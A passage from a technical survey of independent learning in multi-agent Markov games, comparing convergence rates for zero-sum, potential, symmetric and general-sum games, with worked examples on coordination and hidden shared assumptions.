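in every round at once and from every starting state. Here $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The exponent comes from a simple count. Once $\tau$ is small, the gap is roughly proportional to it, and each cover lowers $\tau$ by a fraction proportional to $\tau^4$. Reaching a given $\tau$ thus takes about $\tau^{-4}$ covers, and the assumption on travel times limits how long a cover lasts.

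The next table converts the rates into numbers of rounds, omitting constants and logarithms. It also lists what the two players must share besides the algorithm.

| Method | Gap after $t$ rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | What the players share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | $t^{-1/8}$ | $10^8$ | $10^{16}$ | Phases of equal length, set from a bound on $L$ |
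| Cai and colleagues | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | Over $10^9$ | Over $10^{18}$ | Step-size schedules |
| Chen and colleagues | $t^{-1/8}$, in expectation | $10^8$ | $10^{16}$ | Step sizes and the timetable for value updates |
| Zhang | $t^{-1/4}$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ | Initial estimates and one constant |

Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds with Zhang's algorithm and more than 500 times as many with Cai and colleagues' algorithm. But the omitted constants are large. For a game with two actions per player, $L = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, where values range from 0 to 10, the expression in Zhang's theorem takes nearly three trillion rounds to fall to 1. Zhang reports no experiments, so it is unclear how much faster the algorithm is in practice than its bound suggests.

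The exponent probably can't improve much. Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under a mean-square measure, uncoupled learners with bandit feedback can't achieve a rate faster than $t^{-1/4}$, even in one-state games. Faster rates are possible in such games if the players also see each other's actions, so part of the slowness comes from independence.

The algorithm is also rational against any opponent whose policy converges. The proof tracks the reciprocals of the learner's action probabilities instead of using the argument about one-action games. It shows that an action earning $d$ less than the best one ends up with a probability of order $\tau/d$. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the probabilities of inferior actions also go to zero, and the worst actions are always the least likely. The result gives no convergence rate, so a learner may take arbitrarily long to exploit a weak opponent.

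The self-play theorem relies on some hidden coordination. Both players start with $w(s) = z(s) = 1/2$ everywhere, see the same states and can recover the same rewards, so their values and temperatures are identical in every round even though they exchange no messages. This avoids the problem of estimates that fail to cancel, which Sayin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have to handle in their proofs. The problem would return if the players started from different estimates, or if separate noise affected the payoff each of them observed. The rationality result does not require the players to match, because it allows any opponent.

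### Potential functions and independent gradients

Team games are easier for a different reason, which is that an improvement for one agent is an improvement for all. Markov potential games keep much of this advantage without requiring equal rewards. There must be a single function $\Phi$ of all the policies such that, whenever one agent changes its policy,

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

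In a team game, $\Phi$ is the common reward. A separate potential function for the matrix game in each state isn't enough, because the agents may prefer different next states.

The equation means that an agent's gradient of its own reward is also its part of the gradient of $\Phi$. If all the agents follow their own gradients at once, they jointly climb $\Phi$, although none of them knows the function. With a small enough step size $\eta$, each joint step satisfies

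$$\Phi(\pi^{t+1}) - \Phi(\pi^t) \ge \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\lVert \pi^{t+1} - \pi^t \rVert^2.$$

Since $\Phi$ can't rise forever, the steps must shrink. Where they reach zero, no agent can gain by a small change in its policy. If play keeps reaching every state, no agent can gain by a large change either, because in an MDP the gradient is zero only at optimal policies, so the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. In 2021, Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, showing that agents with exact gradients come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The same reasoning shows that a single agent reaches a best response against fixed opponents, so the method is also rational.

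The equilibrium may be a poor one. Take the two robots that earn 10 if they meet at the first point and 1 if they meet at the second. If they choose the first with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then

$$\Phi = 10pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial p} = 11q - 1.$$

The robots learn to meet at the good point if both start with a probability above $1/11$ of going there, and at the bad point if both start below that threshold. Starting at even odds therefore leads them to the good point here, but a heavier penalty for missing each other there would raise the threshold above one half, as in the climbing game.

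The step size is also a form of coordination. Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 when their actions match. If they start mismatched and use a step size of $\eta = 1$, they swap actions forever, just as they do when both always switch to a best response. With $\eta = 0.1$, they approach an even mix of actions, from which any noise would lead them to a match. How small the step size must be depends on how strongly the agents affect one another, and every agent's step size must be small enough. An agent that estimates its gradient from its own rewards also needs the others to keep their policies fixed while it collects those rewards, typically for an episode, so the episodes act as common phases.

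### Phases, inertia and satisficing

In Arslan and Yüksel's exploration phases, values change faster than policies, which is the opposite of the zero-sum methods. Long phases give the agents reliable estimates of their best responses.

The process is then a random walk among deterministic joint policies. It ends at an equilibrium if the game is weakly acyclic, which means that from any joint policy, some sequence of single-agent switches to best responses leads to an equilibrium. Inertia gives every such sequence a positive probability. With three agents who each switch with probability one half when they have a unique better policy, the chance that only the next agent in the sequence switches is at least 1 in 8. If the path takes four switches, the agents complete it within four phases with probability at least 1 in 4,096, and they can try again indefinitely. All team games are weakly acyclic,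 but matching pennies is not, because it has no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

In 2023, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel relaxed the requirement that phases be synchronised by keeping the Q-learning step size constant. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of an old estimate falls below 1 per cent after 44 updates, so data from before a partner's last change of policy soon have little effect. Agents can then choose their phases separately, within limits, and still reach equilibrium with high probability. They never stop exploring, so against a stationary opponent they come close to a best response but do not quite meet the definition of rationality.

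Their 2021 work on satisficing covers games that need mixed policies. A satisficing agent keeps its policy whenever it is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response. Otherwise, it may switch to any policy, even a worse one. This freedom helps in matching pennies. Suppose both players always show heads, so that player 1 is satisfied and player 2 is not. If player 2 switched to its best response, tails, the usual cycle of best responses would begin. If it instead switches to showing heads with probability 0.3, neither player is satisfied, so both may move and can jump to the equilibrium together.

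Such a path exists in every two-player game. If player 1 is satisfied and player 2 is not, player 2 can move gradually towards a best response while player 1 stays put. If player 1 remains satisfied until player 2 is satisfied too, they have reached an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. If player 1 becomes dissatisfied first, both players are dissatisfied and therefore free to jump to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Player 2 can also skip the gradual movement and jump straight to the point where one of these changes occurs.

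A similar argument works for any number of players in a symmetric game, where swapping the players' roles changes nothing. Two players with the same policy are then either both satisfied or both dissatisfied. Dissatisfied players can copy others until everyone shares one policy. At that point the players are either at an equilibrium or all dissatisfied and free to switch policies.

The learning algorithm for symmetric games searches for such a path at random. Agents estimate their own values during a common phase, keep their policies if those seem good enough, and otherwise may draw new ones from a finite grid. In self-play, they reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with high probability, without seeing one another's actions. But nothing guides the draws, so if ten players each have to pick one particular policy out of 11 at the same moment, the chance is about 1 in 26 billion. The method resembles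 regret testing, and the exponential lower bounds on reaching equilibrium suggest that a fast version that works in general is unlikely.

### General-sum games

Without a zero-sum, potential or symmetric structure, the target has to be weaker. In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues gave independent learners a guarantee for reaching coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in all discounted general-sum games. Their algorithm is a layered form of optimistic mirror descent whose step sizes increase on a fixed schedule. The optimistic gradient steps described above are also a form of optimistic mirror descent.

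The first result covers games that last $H$ steps per episode. After $T$ episodes, the history of play is a CCE with an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. The guarantee covers deviations to policies that depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Earlier work by Liad Erez and colleagues allowed only deviations that depend on the current state, and assumed that players don't affect one another's transitions. The rate worsens quickly as episodes get longer. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 22 episodes if $H = 1$, 215,000 if $H = 5$ and 22 billion if $H = 10$.

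These figures apply to players who learn, after each episode, the exact value of each of their own actions against the others' policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a version for players who see only the states and their own actions and costs, provided the states are sufficiently reachable.

A discounted game never ends, but rewards far in the future hardly count, so the players can treat it as a game with a limited number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each halving of the permitted error adds about seven steps. The required number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$ but much more slowly than an exponential. The same paper's hardness theorem doesn't rule out quasi-polynomial algorithms. The hardness result for stationary CCEs doesn't apply here, because the equilibrium is a mixture of policies that change from episode to episode.

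Mixtures of this kind have often required hidden coordination. In V-learning, an earlier decentralised method, the players learn separately but must draw the same random number to replay the result. Suppose two robots have learned to alternate at the doorway, the first going ahead in odd episodes and the second in even ones. If one replays an odd episode and the other an even one, they may collide or both wait. Another method, SPoCMAR, needs common random bits during learning as well. Yorulmaz and colleagues need no shared randomness at either stage, because their guarantee is about play that has already happened.

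This result depends on self-play. Regret stays low because the other players' policies change predictably, and the earlier barriers to no regret still apply against an adversarial opponent. The result also does not provide convergence in Bowling and Veloso's sense. The history of play can be an approximate CCE while the current policies keep changing, and a player may still be able to gain by responding to the others' current policies.
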